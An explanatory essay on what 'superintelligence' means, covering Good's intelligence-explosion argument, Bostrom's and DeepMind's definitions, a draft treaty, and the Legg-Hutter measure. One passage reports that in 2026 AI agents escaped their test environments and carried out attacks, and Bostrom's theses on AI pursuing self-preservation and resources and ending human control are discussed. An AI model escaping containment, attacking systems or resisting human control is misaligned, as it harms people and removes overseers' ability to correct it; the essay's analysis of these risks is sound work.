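# Superintelligence: what the word means and how much weight untestable AI scenarios deserve

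## What is claimed about superintelligence

Superintelligence means an intellect far beyond the human level in nearly all kinds of thinking. Nobody has built one. The word now almost always refers to a future machine, though some writers apply it to surgically or genetically enhanced human brains, or to very large and well-organized groups of minds. Philosophers, engineers, company heads and newspaper columnists all make claims about superintelligence, and they often disagree because they are talking about different things.

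Artificial intelligence (AI) is the craft of making computers do work that takes thought when people do it, and the term also refers to the resulting systems. Most of today's systems use a trained model, which is a large network of numbers. A training procedure runs the network on large amounts of example data and adjusts the numbers until it captures patterns that carry over to new cases, so programmers do not write its rules by hand. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system about as able as a typical person on most mental tasks, so a superintelligence would be far more able than AGI. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers or users intend.

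### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The thought that machines might overtake people is about as old as the electronic computer. Muehlhauser (2012) quotes the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that thinking machines, once started, would not take long "to outstrip our feeble powers". The version that people still argue over comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked beside Turing on German codes during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. With the steps written out, the argument runs:

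1. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
2. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, including one better than itself.
3. That better machine could do the same in its turn, and so could its successors.
4. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make.

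Good attached a condition to the last step, which was that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who quote the passage often drop these words. The filmmaker James Barrat, who went through Good's papers for a book on AI, explains in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that they imply Good did not expect people to work out how to control the machine by themselves.

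Most of the dispute is about step 3. The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument its most careful form in *The Singularity* (2010) ("singularity" is another word for the explosion and what follows it). His version has three premises: there will be human-level AI; soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human; and soon after that there will be AI far more intelligent than any human. He qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops capable designers from using their ability, such as a war, an energy shortage, a legal ban or a lack of interest.

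The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Without it, machines could improve with every generation and still never produce an intelligence explosion. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before (assuming, for now, that such percentages mean something), then after 49 generations the machines are more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first designer. But if returns diminish, so that a gain of 10% leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, the machines never get more than about 21% above the starting point, however many generations follow.

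Chalmers finds the proportionality thesis plausible, though he grants that diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious obstacle of its kind. His evidence is that small differences between people seem to produce large differences in what they design. He contrasts Turing, who designed the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing important. This is weak evidence because Turing had gifted colleagues and the support of a wartime government, so it is hard to say how much of the difference was due to him alone.

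Faster thinking is different from better thinking. If computers double in speed with every two years of design work, and the designers run on those computers, then the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Chalmers points out that physics would cut the series short, and that an explosion in speed could happen without an explosion in intelligence, or the reverse.

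### Bostrom's book and the public debate

For decades the argument appeared mostly on internet forums and in popular books. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, brought it to a wide audience with *Superintelligence* (2014). Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended the book, and Musk gave $10 million for research on keeping AI safe. Many columnists responded that AI at the time was very limited. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review in the journal *Futures*, Brundage (2015) replied that they had missed the point, because Bostrom accepted that highly intelligent machines might be decades away but argued that keeping them safe was a large enough challenge to warrant serious research already.

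Bostrom also expressed the explosion as a formula, in which the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it further. The effort grows slowly while human engineers supply it. Past a "crossover point", the system supplies most of the effort itself, so each improvement adds to the effort behind the next. Growth then speeds up unless the difficulty rises just as fast.

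Brundage collects three doubts about this picture:

- The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that more money for a technology (a stand-in for effort) strongly affects how fast it improves.
- The economist Robin Hanson holds that "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many mental tasks by means of many separate skills. There is no one place to improve it, so a single project is unlikely to race ahead of the rest of the world.
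- The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that machines might hit a wall of growing complexity, perhaps the same one that human minds face. He added that nobody knew enough to offer more than an informed guess.

Hanson's objection leaves room for superintelligence that arrives gradually and in many hands. Bengio's, if he is right, rules out much more.

### Four claims that people run together

A person who says "superintelligence is coming" may mean any of the following, or all of them at once:

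1. Superintelligence is possible.
2. It will come by some date.
3. It would be dangerous, or very good, for people.
4. We should act now.

Each needs its own support, and it is quite consistent to accept one and stop there.

The case that superintelligence is possible is fairly strong. Chalmers argues that evolution produced human intelligence without forethought, so engineers, who have forethought, should be able to match it, and that it would be surprising if evolution had only just reached the upper limit of intelligence. One could object that the brain does something no machine can copy, but Chalmers sees little evidence for that. Even if superintelligence is possible, it may never be built, because governments may forbid it or people may stop wanting to build it. Chalmers thought motives like these were the most likely reason an intelligence explosion would not happen.

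Predictions of when advanced AI will arrive have a poor record. Good, as quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century. Bostrom observes that the expected arrival of human-level AI has receded by one year per year since the 1940s, and has often been about two decades away. This is a good reason to distrust confident dates, but a much weaker reason to call superintelligence impossible, because early researchers underestimated the difficulty and how much remains is still unknown.

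In 2026, some forecasters expect superintelligence within years, while others don't expect it for decades, if at all. The disagreement grew sharper that year after AI agents escaped their test environments and carried out attacks, which some observers saw as early signs of a loss of control. However, an escape by today's systems does not show that far more capable ones are near.

The explosion argument settles little about whether the outcome would be beneficial, and Good himself changed his mind about that without retracting the argument. His 1965 paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." In 1998, in biographical notes that Barrat later found, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced with "extinction".

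Bostrom adds two premises to argue that great intelligence could lead to great danger. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a very intelligent machine need not be kind. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that very different final goals favor many of the same means, such as staying in existence and gathering resources. Together, they suggest that a superintelligence with carelessly chosen goals could come into conflict with people without bearing them any ill will. A reader can accept Good's five steps but reject either thesis, or accept both theses and still believe that engineers will manage to choose the goals well, in which case the same machine might end poverty and disease.

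People who agree that superintelligence would be dangerous can still disagree about what to do. Late in life, Good thought that international competition made it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. Someone who shares that view has reason to be gloomy but no reason to campaign. Others may accept the danger but think it is too early for useful work, because nobody yet knows what the machines will look like. Brundage disagrees, arguing that the safety problem is hard enough to justify serious research well before the machines exist. Bostrom goes further and says that the prospect would deserve the utmost seriousness even if its probability were moderately small. The case for acting therefore does not depend on a confident prediction of when the machines will arrive, but it does require some reason to think that acting early will help.

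Separating these claims matters because evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another. When a new model beats experts on a mathematics test, the result is evidence about how fast abilities are growing, but we can infer very little from it about what goals a later system would have. A story of a chatbot behaving badly may be relevant to alignment, but it is hardly a reason to expect superintelligence by 2030.

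### A sample claim

The following sentence is an invention for this reference, not a quotation, but it resembles many that people make in earnest:

"One day an AI will stand to us as we stand to ants, and it will end human control of the future."

The sentence assumes that superintelligence is possible and predicts that it will arrive, at no stated date, and cause a particular harm. It contains no recommendation about what anyone should do, although most listeners will hear a call to action in it. Much of its persuasive force comes from the comparison with ants, and it contains no argument that a gap in intelligence would lead to a loss of control.

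The sample claim will go through seven checks, and each may repair a part of it or give a reason to drop that part:

1. Fix the definition. What must an AI be able to do, and how much better than people, before the sentence is true of it?
2. Ask whether anyone can measure it. Could a test tell a superintelligence from a system that is merely very good?
3. Test the analogy. Which facts about people and ants would also hold of an AI and people?
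4. Find what would count against the claim. Is there any observation that "one day" does not excuse?
5. Turn it into forecasts. Which dated statements follow from it, so that somebody can turn out to be wrong?
6. Decide what weight it deserves. How much should people give up to avoid a danger that they cannot yet test?
7. Separate evidence from alarm and promotion. Who is making the claim, what do they stand to gain, and what is left of it once the frightening or flattering words are gone?

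## Choosing a definition of superintelligence

Writers on superintelligence disagree about which mental tasks count, which people the machine has to beat, and by how much. Some use the word far more loosely. A US order of September 2026, for example, makes "Super Intelligence" a synonym for AI. The sample claim is only that an AI will "stand to us as we stand to ants". This leaves all of these points open, so two people could watch the same machine at work and disagree about whether the claim had come true.

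### Bostrom's definition and its three forms

Most writers start from Bostrom's 2014 book, which defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". *AI as IA* (2025) quotes this passage and includes Bostrom's note that he leaves open how the intellect works and whether it has conscious experience. A machine with no inner life could therefore qualify. Leaving these questions open is sensible because people can then argue about what such an intellect would do without first solving the problem of consciousness.

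Other gaps in the definition cause more trouble. It doesn't specify how much "greatly" means, which exceptions "virtually all" allows, or whose interest determines what is "of interest". Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, a lecture mostly hostile to the book, reports that Bostrom himself concedes the definition is vague.

The comparison group also changes from one text to the next. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) compares a superintelligence with the best human brains, as does Bostrom's contribution to Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009). The definition above mentions only "humans", but another passage in the book, which Wilks quotes, again uses "the best current human minds". *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) quotes an even higher standard from the same book, "strong superintelligence", meaning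 an intelligence vastly greater than that of all living people combined.

These standards can give different answers. Suppose an AI writes, calculates and plans better than nine people in ten, but in every field some specialist still beats it. It would count as superintelligent if the standard is exceeding most humans in virtually all domains, but not if the standard is exceeding the best humans.

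The requirement of many domains excludes calculators and chess programs, which have beaten us in their own narrow fields for years. But *AI as IA* points out that Bostrom also writes of "domain-specific" superintelligences, which vastly surpass people in one field and are useless outside it. Someone who says that superintelligence already exists may mean one of these. If so, they are right, but the sample claim is no closer to coming true.

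Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence by the way in which each would beat us. *Superintelligence 5*, the notes of an online reading group on the book, summarizes them:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that work together. It is best at tasks that divide into parts, and it improves when it gains members or organizes them better.
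- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, much as people can do work that other animals cannot.

The notes use the example of searching the internet for one fact to explain how adding speed differs from adding people. A person working at ten times normal speed would find the fact in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side would finish only a little sooner than one. Large groups also spend effort communicating, and companies and governments tend to react more slowly than the people in them.

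Bostrom thinks these differences matter less in the long run, because a superintelligence of any one form could eventually develop the technology for the other two. Wilks finds this odd. He argues that faster processors alone have not improved AI, and he credits better theories and algorithms and larger machines. His objection partly misses Bostrom's point, which is about what very fast researchers could invent, not about speed turning into insight. But Bostrom still needs a reason to think that a merely fast mind could make those inventions.

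Wilks also points out that fast calculators have existed for decades and nobody considers them intelligent, but they are not a counterexample, because a speed superintelligence has to do everything a human mind can do. His better point is that a body limits what a fast mind can get done. With a superfast mind he could compute statistics about the names in a telephone directory, but his hands would still turn the pages at the ordinary rate. Similarly, an AI would lose much of its lead if it had to wait for laboratory cultures to grow or for parts to arrive.

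*Speed superintelligence*, Pablo's entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, defines the speed form by what "a typical human mind can do, but much faster". A typical mind might never find a proof that the best mathematicians can find, even in a thousand years. So under this wording, a speed superintelligence could fail to outperform the best human minds, although Bostrom presents it as one of the forms superintelligence can take.

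### Grading one domain at a time

Some writers on AI safety avoid a single overall comparison. They grade a machine separately in each domain, from the bottom up:

1. Subhuman: most people do better.
2. Par-human: the machine is about as good as most people, with some strengths and some weaknesses.
3. Weakly superhuman: it usually beats everyone, though the best people sometimes win.
4. Strongly superhuman: it beats everyone by a wide margin.
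5. Optimal: nothing could do better.

To count as a superintelligence, a machine must reach one of the top two grades in every cognitive domain. The grade "optimal" is needed because in some tasks no machine can outperform humans by a wide margin. A careful child can force a draw at tic-tac-toe against any opponent, so without this grade no machine could qualify as a superintelligence.

The word "every" makes this a strict test, since one persistent weakness disqualifies a machine. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect such weaknesses to be normal because they predict that AI will be a "strange intelligence", superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others. Even within one domain, they expect it to mix superhuman insight with mistakes that few people would make. If they are right, an AI might run whole laboratories but fail a puzzle that children can solve. It would then not count as superintelligent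 on this scale, and anyone relying on the scale for a warning would never get one.

The result also depends on how mental tasks are divided into domains. If games count as one domain, a machine that plays all of them well gets one top grade; if they count as fifty, it gets fifty. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that every way of sorting and weighting mental tasks involves arbitrary choices, so no single number can rank all minds. They add that "human-level" is a shifting standard, because people stopped treating chess as a peak of intellect once machines had mastered it. It is also human-centered, they say, because apes presumably have general intelligence too. This is a strong objection to ranking ants, people and machines on one scale, but a much weaker one to a claim that lists its tasks, because critics can dispute the list.

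### DeepMind's team of experts

People also get better at tasks as their tools improve, so a comparison with "humans" has to specify which tools the humans may use. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Google DeepMind published in June 2026 and has since revised, addresses this problem. It uses "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) for a system that is superhuman across virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. This threshold is inspired by the Legg-Hutter measure, a mathematical definition of intelligence, but is stated in words.

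They compare an ASI's performance with the best that a large, well-coordinated group of people, recruited from the entire population, could hypothetically achieve, whether one brilliant member does the work or all of them do it together. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* similarly describes a superintelligence as outperforming collective human expertise.

Genewein and colleagues then add that an ASI should reliably outperform groups of tens of thousands of experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology and textbooks of 2010. It should also be at least ten times faster, doing in a year or less what would take an entire research field or a very large company a decade.

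The date keeps the standard fixed. If people may use whatever tools they have at the time, the standard rises with every new tool. In the extreme case, people could build an ASI and use it to do the task, so they would always equal the machine and no machine could count as superhuman. According to Genewein and colleagues, ten years with the technology of 2010 would not be enough to do this.

They also considered and rejected the "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system is an ASI if it does as well alone as it does with a large group of people helping it. In chess, the test would be whether a grandmaster's advice still improves the engine's play. One drawback is that the bar might be much higher, because people equipped with AI could perhaps keep contributing something to systems far above the human level. The name could also mislead readers into thinking that people would no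 longer be needed. Even if people had nothing to add to the thinking, somebody would still have to direct the system toward results that people find worthwhile.

The definition they kept is unusually clear about whom an AI must outperform and by how much. Its weakness is that nobody is going to give 20,000 experts ten years and a stock of old computers, so a judge would have to estimate what those experts might have achieved, and any close case would depend on that estimate.

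### Defining superintelligence by the harm it could do

Article II of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines an ASI very differently, as any AI whose cognitive performance is superhuman enough that it could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published this draft treaty in November 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence.

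This definition has an awkward effect on a very common claim, "Superintelligence could destroy us":

1. Under Article II, "superintelligence" means an AI that is able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.
2. If we put that meaning in place of the word, the claim becomes "An AI that could destroy humanity could destroy humanity."
3. This is true whatever the world is like, just as it is true that every widow has lost a spouse. It would be true even if no such AI were possible.
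4. So the claim tells us nothing about any machine, and no evidence about machines could support it or count against it.
5. The open question is whether anything will ever meet the definition.

Bostrom's definition leaves open whether an AI will far outperform people and whether such an AI could destroy them. Article II merges these two questions into one. This causes problems only when a speaker switches definitions partway through an argument. The speaker might use rising test scores to argue that superintelligence in Bostrom's sense is near, then add that superintelligence could destroy us, which is certain only under the treaty's definition. Both statements may be true, but together they do not show that an AI that far outperforms people could destroy them.

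Scher and colleagues use the word in both senses, since their introduction describes ASI as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". But their argument doesn't depend on switching between the senses, because they give separate reasons for fear, including that developers can't tell for certain why a trained model made a particular choice. These reasons are especially important because the definition covers only what an AI could do, so it can't establish the claim in the treaty's preamble that the development of superintelligence "would lead to the deaths of all people".

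Under a definition by consequence, whether an AI counts as a superintelligence depends on the state of the world as well as on the machine. If an AI could destroy humanity only with an engineered virus, and governments then stockpiled a cure, it would no longer be a superintelligence, even though it was as intelligent as before.

A defender of the draft can fairly reply that a treaty needs a legal trigger, not a scientific concept, and the draft supplies one. It presumes that any unauthorized AI development that breaks the treaty's limits is meant to create an ASI. Inspectors can measure compliance with those limits without having to decide whether a program could end the human race. The main limit is on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The treaty bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10<sup>22</sup>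 and 10<sup>24</sup>. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous, and they deliberately set the thresholds low.

The definition does no harm inside the treaty, where it mainly serves to record what the signatories fear. But anyone who uses Article II in a debate about whether AI is dangerous has assumed part of the answer.

### A proposal to give up generality

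Every definition so far, except the treaty's, requires a machine to be good at nearly everything. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that this is the wrong goal. They mainly criticize the term AGI, but their argument applies to any definition that adds "super" to general intelligence.

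They begin by arguing that human intelligence is not general. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest chess player ever, yet ordinary computers play far better, so he is good only compared with other humans, who are bad at chess. Evolution fitted us for a small range of tasks, and we overlook the others because we cannot do them. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no single learning method works best on every problem. A system with limited resources should therefore do better by concentrating on a few tasks, and they doubt that one AI will ever be the best at both folding proteins and folding laundry.

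One proposed alternative to AGI is "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system has this intelligence if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. The measure is how quickly the system learns something new.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had already objected that this line of argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a human brain could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have little time and memory, and so can handle only a tiny part of the problems that exist. Both sides have a point, because Hassabis and Musk are describing what a brain could learn without those limits.

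The proposal has a clear advantage for judging claims about superintelligence because it considers what a system could learn by next week as well as what it can do today, and either might be dangerous. But it still depends on generality, since a system that can learn to beat people at any human task has a very general ability to learn, even if it never holds all the skills at once. Speed of learning is also an incomplete measure, because somebody has to choose the skill level the system must reach. One system may reach a beginner's level in an hour while another takes a month to become a champion. Goldfeder and colleagues also concede that they have not defined which tasks are useful, so the question of which tasks count remains open.

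### Three test cases

Definitions are easier to compare when we apply them to the same three machines. The first is a chess engine. The second is a million copies of one average expert, all working together and each thinking ten times as fast as a person. The third is one of the most capable AI models of 2026, with very uneven abilities.

| Definition | Chess engine | A million fast copies | Frontier model of 2026 |
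|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | No: it has only one domain | Yes as a speed or collective form, but doubtful against the best human minds | No: too many gaps |
| Grades by domain | No: a top grade in chess only | Doubtful: numbers may not give a wide margin in every domain | No: its grades run from subhuman to superhuman |
| Genewein and colleagues | No: they exclude game-playing specialists | Open: plenty of labor, perhaps too little talent | No: it is not yet general enough even for AGI |
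| Scher and colleagues | No | Unknown: it depends partly on the world's defenses | No sign of it, but the treaty would presume that an unauthorized new run above the limit aimed at ASI |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | No: it cannot learn other tasks | Probably not: the copies learn fast, but only what an average expert can learn | No: it cannot learn to beat people at every task |

The definitions all give the same result for the chess engine but different results for the million copies. The DeepMind bar shows why. If we take "tens of thousands" to mean 20,000, the human team puts in 20,000 × 10 = 200,000 years of expert work. The copies put in 1,000,000 × 10 = 10 million years of work in a single year, which is fifty times as much. But the human team may include a genius, while the copies are identical and average. Genewein and colleagues say that a system that performs at expert level, but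 not above it, across a broad set of tasks would lie between AGI and ASI. Each copy fits that description, but whether the whole collection ranks higher depends on how far effort can replace talent.

The history of science gives some reason to doubt that a million extra researchers would achieve a million times what one achieves. In the comments under *Superintelligence 5*, one reader says he counted significant advances on four lists and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. He concludes that adding scientists now achieves almost nothing. Others reply that the easy discoveries came first, and a physicist says each of his experiments had to be much harder than the one before. The count comes from a forum comment and deserves little weight, but if either explanation is right, scientific progress would grow much more slowly than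 the number of researchers.

People disagree about whether frontier models count as superintelligent. Genewein and colleagues list feats by the AI systems of 2026, including translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks and finding nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. They nevertheless describe current models as superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough". Earlier models were also uneven. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives GPT-5, a model from 2025, a score of 57% on a test framework with ten cognitive domains, and describes such models as strong in reading, writing and mathematics but poor at storing long-term memories. People will therefore conclude that superintelligence has arrived or that it is nowhere near, depending on whether they look only at the feats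 or only at the gaps.

### Rules for choosing a definition

No definition is correct for every purpose, but a claim about superintelligence should meet four conditions before anyone spends time checking whether it is true.

1. It names the tasks. "Virtually all domains" is acceptable if it comes with a list and a share of the list that the AI must master, so that a single odd failure doesn't decide the matter.
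2. It names the people on the other side: a typical adult, the best specialist or a team of thousands. It also says what tools they may use.
3. It states the margin, in quality, in time or in both.
4. It keeps consequences out. What the AI can do belongs in the definition, and what happens to us as a result belongs in a separate sentence that could turn out to be false.

The third condition is harder to meet than it looks. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) offers an exact formula, which compares an AI with a group of experts on each family of tasks:

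m = (average score of the AI − average score of the experts) ÷ (s ÷ √n)

Here s is the spread of the differences from task to task, and n is the number of tasks. The AI counts as superhuman in that family if m reaches a set value, such as 2. Suppose it leads by one point in a hundred, with a spread of ten points. It fails on 25 tasks, where m is 1 ÷ (10 ÷ 5) = 0.5, but passes with the same lead on 400 tasks, where m is 1 ÷ (10 ÷ 20) = 2. A high m shows that the lead is probably real but not that it is large, and "far beyond the human level" requires both. The same scale also requires a superintelligence to keep improving itself, so an AI that surpassed every expert and then stopped would not count. The definition should leave out a machine's history for the same reason that it should leave out its consequences.

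The sample claim breaks all four rules, but borrowing most of DeepMind's bar repairs it. The exact figures are open to argument, and that is an improvement on a claim with no figures at all:

"One day an AI will do better work in one year than teams of 20,000 experts could do in ten years with the tools of 2010. It will do so in at least nineteen out of twenty intellectual occupations on a published list, including scientific research, programming, persuasion and managing large projects. It will be to us as we are to ants, and it will end human control of the future."

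The new version names four occupations because they seem the most relevant to a struggle over control, but excelling at them doesn't guarantee winning. An AI could satisfy the first two sentences and still leave people in charge, so anyone who makes the claim now has to give a reason for the last sentence.

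## Measuring ability beyond the human level

The repaired sample claim compares an AI with 20,000 experts who work for ten years, and nobody can run that comparison. Checking the claim requires another way to measure ability above the human level, and it is not obvious that one exists. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, complains that many people expect AI to overtake us, yet nobody can clearly explain how wide the gap is.

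Chen draws on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who divided scientific concepts into classificatory, comparative and quantitative ones. For heat, these would be "hot", "hotter than" and "40 degrees"; for minds, "superintelligent", "more intelligent than" and "a hundred times as intelligent as". "Far beyond the human level" is more than a simple comparison, because "far" refers to a distance. The phrase has a clear meaning only if something about intelligence comes in amounts.

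### The Legg-Hutter measure

The best-known attempt to turn intelligence into an amount comes from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), they surveyed some 70 informal definitions before settling on their own: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they expressed this as a formula:

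Υ(π) = Σ 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

The symbols mean the following:

- π (pi) is the agent, which can be anything that observes and acts, such as a person, an animal or a program.
- μ (mu) is one environment, a small world that answers the agent's actions with new observations and rewards. A maze is an environment, and so is a game of chess against a particular opponent.
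- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could produce, provided that the total reward in each has a limit.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment. Here it runs from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The length depends on which computer runs the program, so Legg and Hutter fix one, the "reference machine".
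- 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ (sigma) means "add up", and Υ (upsilon) is the total, the agent's "universal intelligence".

In words, an agent's intelligence is how well it does across all possible tasks, with simple tasks counting for more than complicated ones.

A toy case with three environments shows how the formula works. Agent A is excellent in the simplest environment and poor in the others, while agent B is fairly good in the simplest and excellent in the others.

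| Environment | A's score | B's score | Weight on machine 1 | Weight on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Most complex | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1/8 | 1/16 |

On machine 1, A scores 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1/4 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.5875 and B scores 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.9 × 1/4 + 0.9 × 1/8 = 0.6375, so B is the more intelligent agent. On machine 2, A scores 0.519 and B scores 0.469, so A is more intelligent. The ranking reverses only because the programs for the two harder environments are one bit longer on machine 2.

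Legg and Hutter knew that the weights depend on the machine. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, they argued that one can pick a machine and keep it, because switching machines changes K by no more than a fixed constant. The constant exists because any such machine can run another's programs through a translator of fixed length. But because K is in an exponent, a translator 100 bits long can change a weight by a factor of up to 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>.

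Hutter himself later co-wrote a much harsher assessment, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), which showed that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective" because it depends on the choice of machine. One could try to find a natural machine, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) mentions Legg and Hutter's suggestion of using the one with the fewest internal states. Another option is to accept only machines that have a short translator on some standard machine, but as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out, somebody still has to choose the standard.

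We also cannot compute the measure, even with a perfect choice of machine. To find the shortest program for an environment, we would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run for a very long time, and no general method can tell which of them will stop. This is the halting problem, and *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) lists it as one of the measure's two major limitations. The formula allows testers to restrict E, the set of environments, to tasks they can run, such as games. They would then have to choose the tasks, which the original measure was meant to avoid.

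So no one can look up the score of a person or an AI. Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, use the measure to support the idea that intelligence is a continuum that extends beyond the human level. They say they do not use it literally. The formula shows that such a continuum can be defined, but also that there are many of them, and that they can rank the same two agents differently.

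### AIXI and the limits of any intelligence

Hutter also described the agent that would get the highest possible score. It is called AIXI, and it works as follows:

1. It begins by treating every computable environment as a possible description of the world, and gives simpler ones a higher probability.
2. After each observation, it raises the probability of the environments that predicted the observation well and lowers the others.
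3. It then works out which course of action would bring the most reward on average across all of them, and takes the first step.
4. It repeats this for as long as it runs, and experiments only when it expects the knowledge to pay off later.

AIXI ranks first because it maximizes the same weighted average that the measure calculates. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* adds the condition that both must use the same reference machine. Even then, AIXI is best only on average. Genewein and colleagues note that a specialized algorithm may beat it on a particular set of tests, and that a fair comparison with a trained model would give AIXI the same training data. Without that data, AIXI would start with no information about Earth.

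Nobody can build AIXI because, like the measure, it is incomputable. Programs can approximate it and improve with more computing power, but for the simplest of them, the computation needed for steady gains grows explosively. AIXI is therefore a theoretical upper limit. It shows that the scale has a top, but not how far below it people are.

In his WIRED essay *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kevin Kelly (2017) asked what evidence we have that the limit of intelligence is well above the human level. Genewein and colleagues think it unlikely that AI will stop near that level, at least if we count groups of AIs. Engineers can speed up a digital mind, enlarge its memory and copy it along with everything it has learned, none of which they can do to a brain. These are good reasons to expect machines to get well past us in speed and quantity of work, but weaker reasons to expect insights that no group of people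 could ever reach.

Genewein and colleagues are also clear that a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". They list several kinds of limit:

- **Physics.** No signal travels faster than light, erasing information costs energy, and a finite space with finite energy can hold only so much information.
- **Time.** Weather, living things and societies change at their own pace, and an AI that cannot simulate them accurately has to wait for them.
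- **Matter.** Building things takes time, energy and materials, and some arrangements of matter are impossible.
- **Ignorance.** Measurements are never complete or perfectly precise, which limits how much anyone can predict or control.
- **Hard computations.** On some problems the work grows so fast that more computing power barely helps. If each extra item doubles the work, a computer that is a million times faster can handle only about 20 more items, since 2<sup>20</sup> is roughly a million.
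- **Logic.** No program can answer every question, and the halting problem is one example.

To illustrate the point about time, Kelly argues that even if the best physicists were a thousand times smarter, they would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He rejects the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress, which he calls "thinkism".

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) study a kind of uncertainty that intelligence alone cannot remove. The main US employment survey had a response rate of about two-thirds in July 2025. Suppose that in a survey with that response rate, 60% of the households that respond answer yes to a question. The true share could be anywhere from 40%, if every missing household would have said no, to about 73%, if they all would have said yes. A larger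 survey with the same response rate would not narrow that range. Narrowing it would take a different kind of data, or an assumption about the missing households that may be false. Dominitz and Manski see no sign that the current kind of AI will handle such problems better than people do. A very capable AI would still need the other data, though it might be better at finding them.

These limits refute the idea that a superintelligence would be like a god. They weaken the sample claim much less, because people face the same limits and an AI would only have to be better than us within them. Genewein and colleagues also admit that the limits rarely settle whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible. The limit on hard computations is often less restrictive than it looks, because it usually applies to finding perfect answers in the worst case, and a good approximate answer may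 take far less work.

### Is there a single scale of intelligence?

Dominitz and Manski welcome Legg and Hutter's focus on how well an agent decides, but they reject the way the two weight environments. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight and justify this by Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the facts is the best. Dominitz and Manski reply that "simplicity" is vague and that they know of no serious reason to believe simple environments are more likely than complex ones. They add that the universe contains many of both, since particles make up galaxies and individuals make up nations.

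The charge of vagueness is only partly fair, because K is exact once somebody has chosen the machine. The other charge is stronger, although there is a partial mathematical defense against it. There are infinitely many environments, so their weights can have a finite total only if almost all of them are close to zero. Only finitely many programs are shorter than any given length, so very long programs must get very little weight under any such scheme. This doesn't determine how fast the weights should fall or which machine should measure the length, and the toy case shows that these details can change which agent scores higher.

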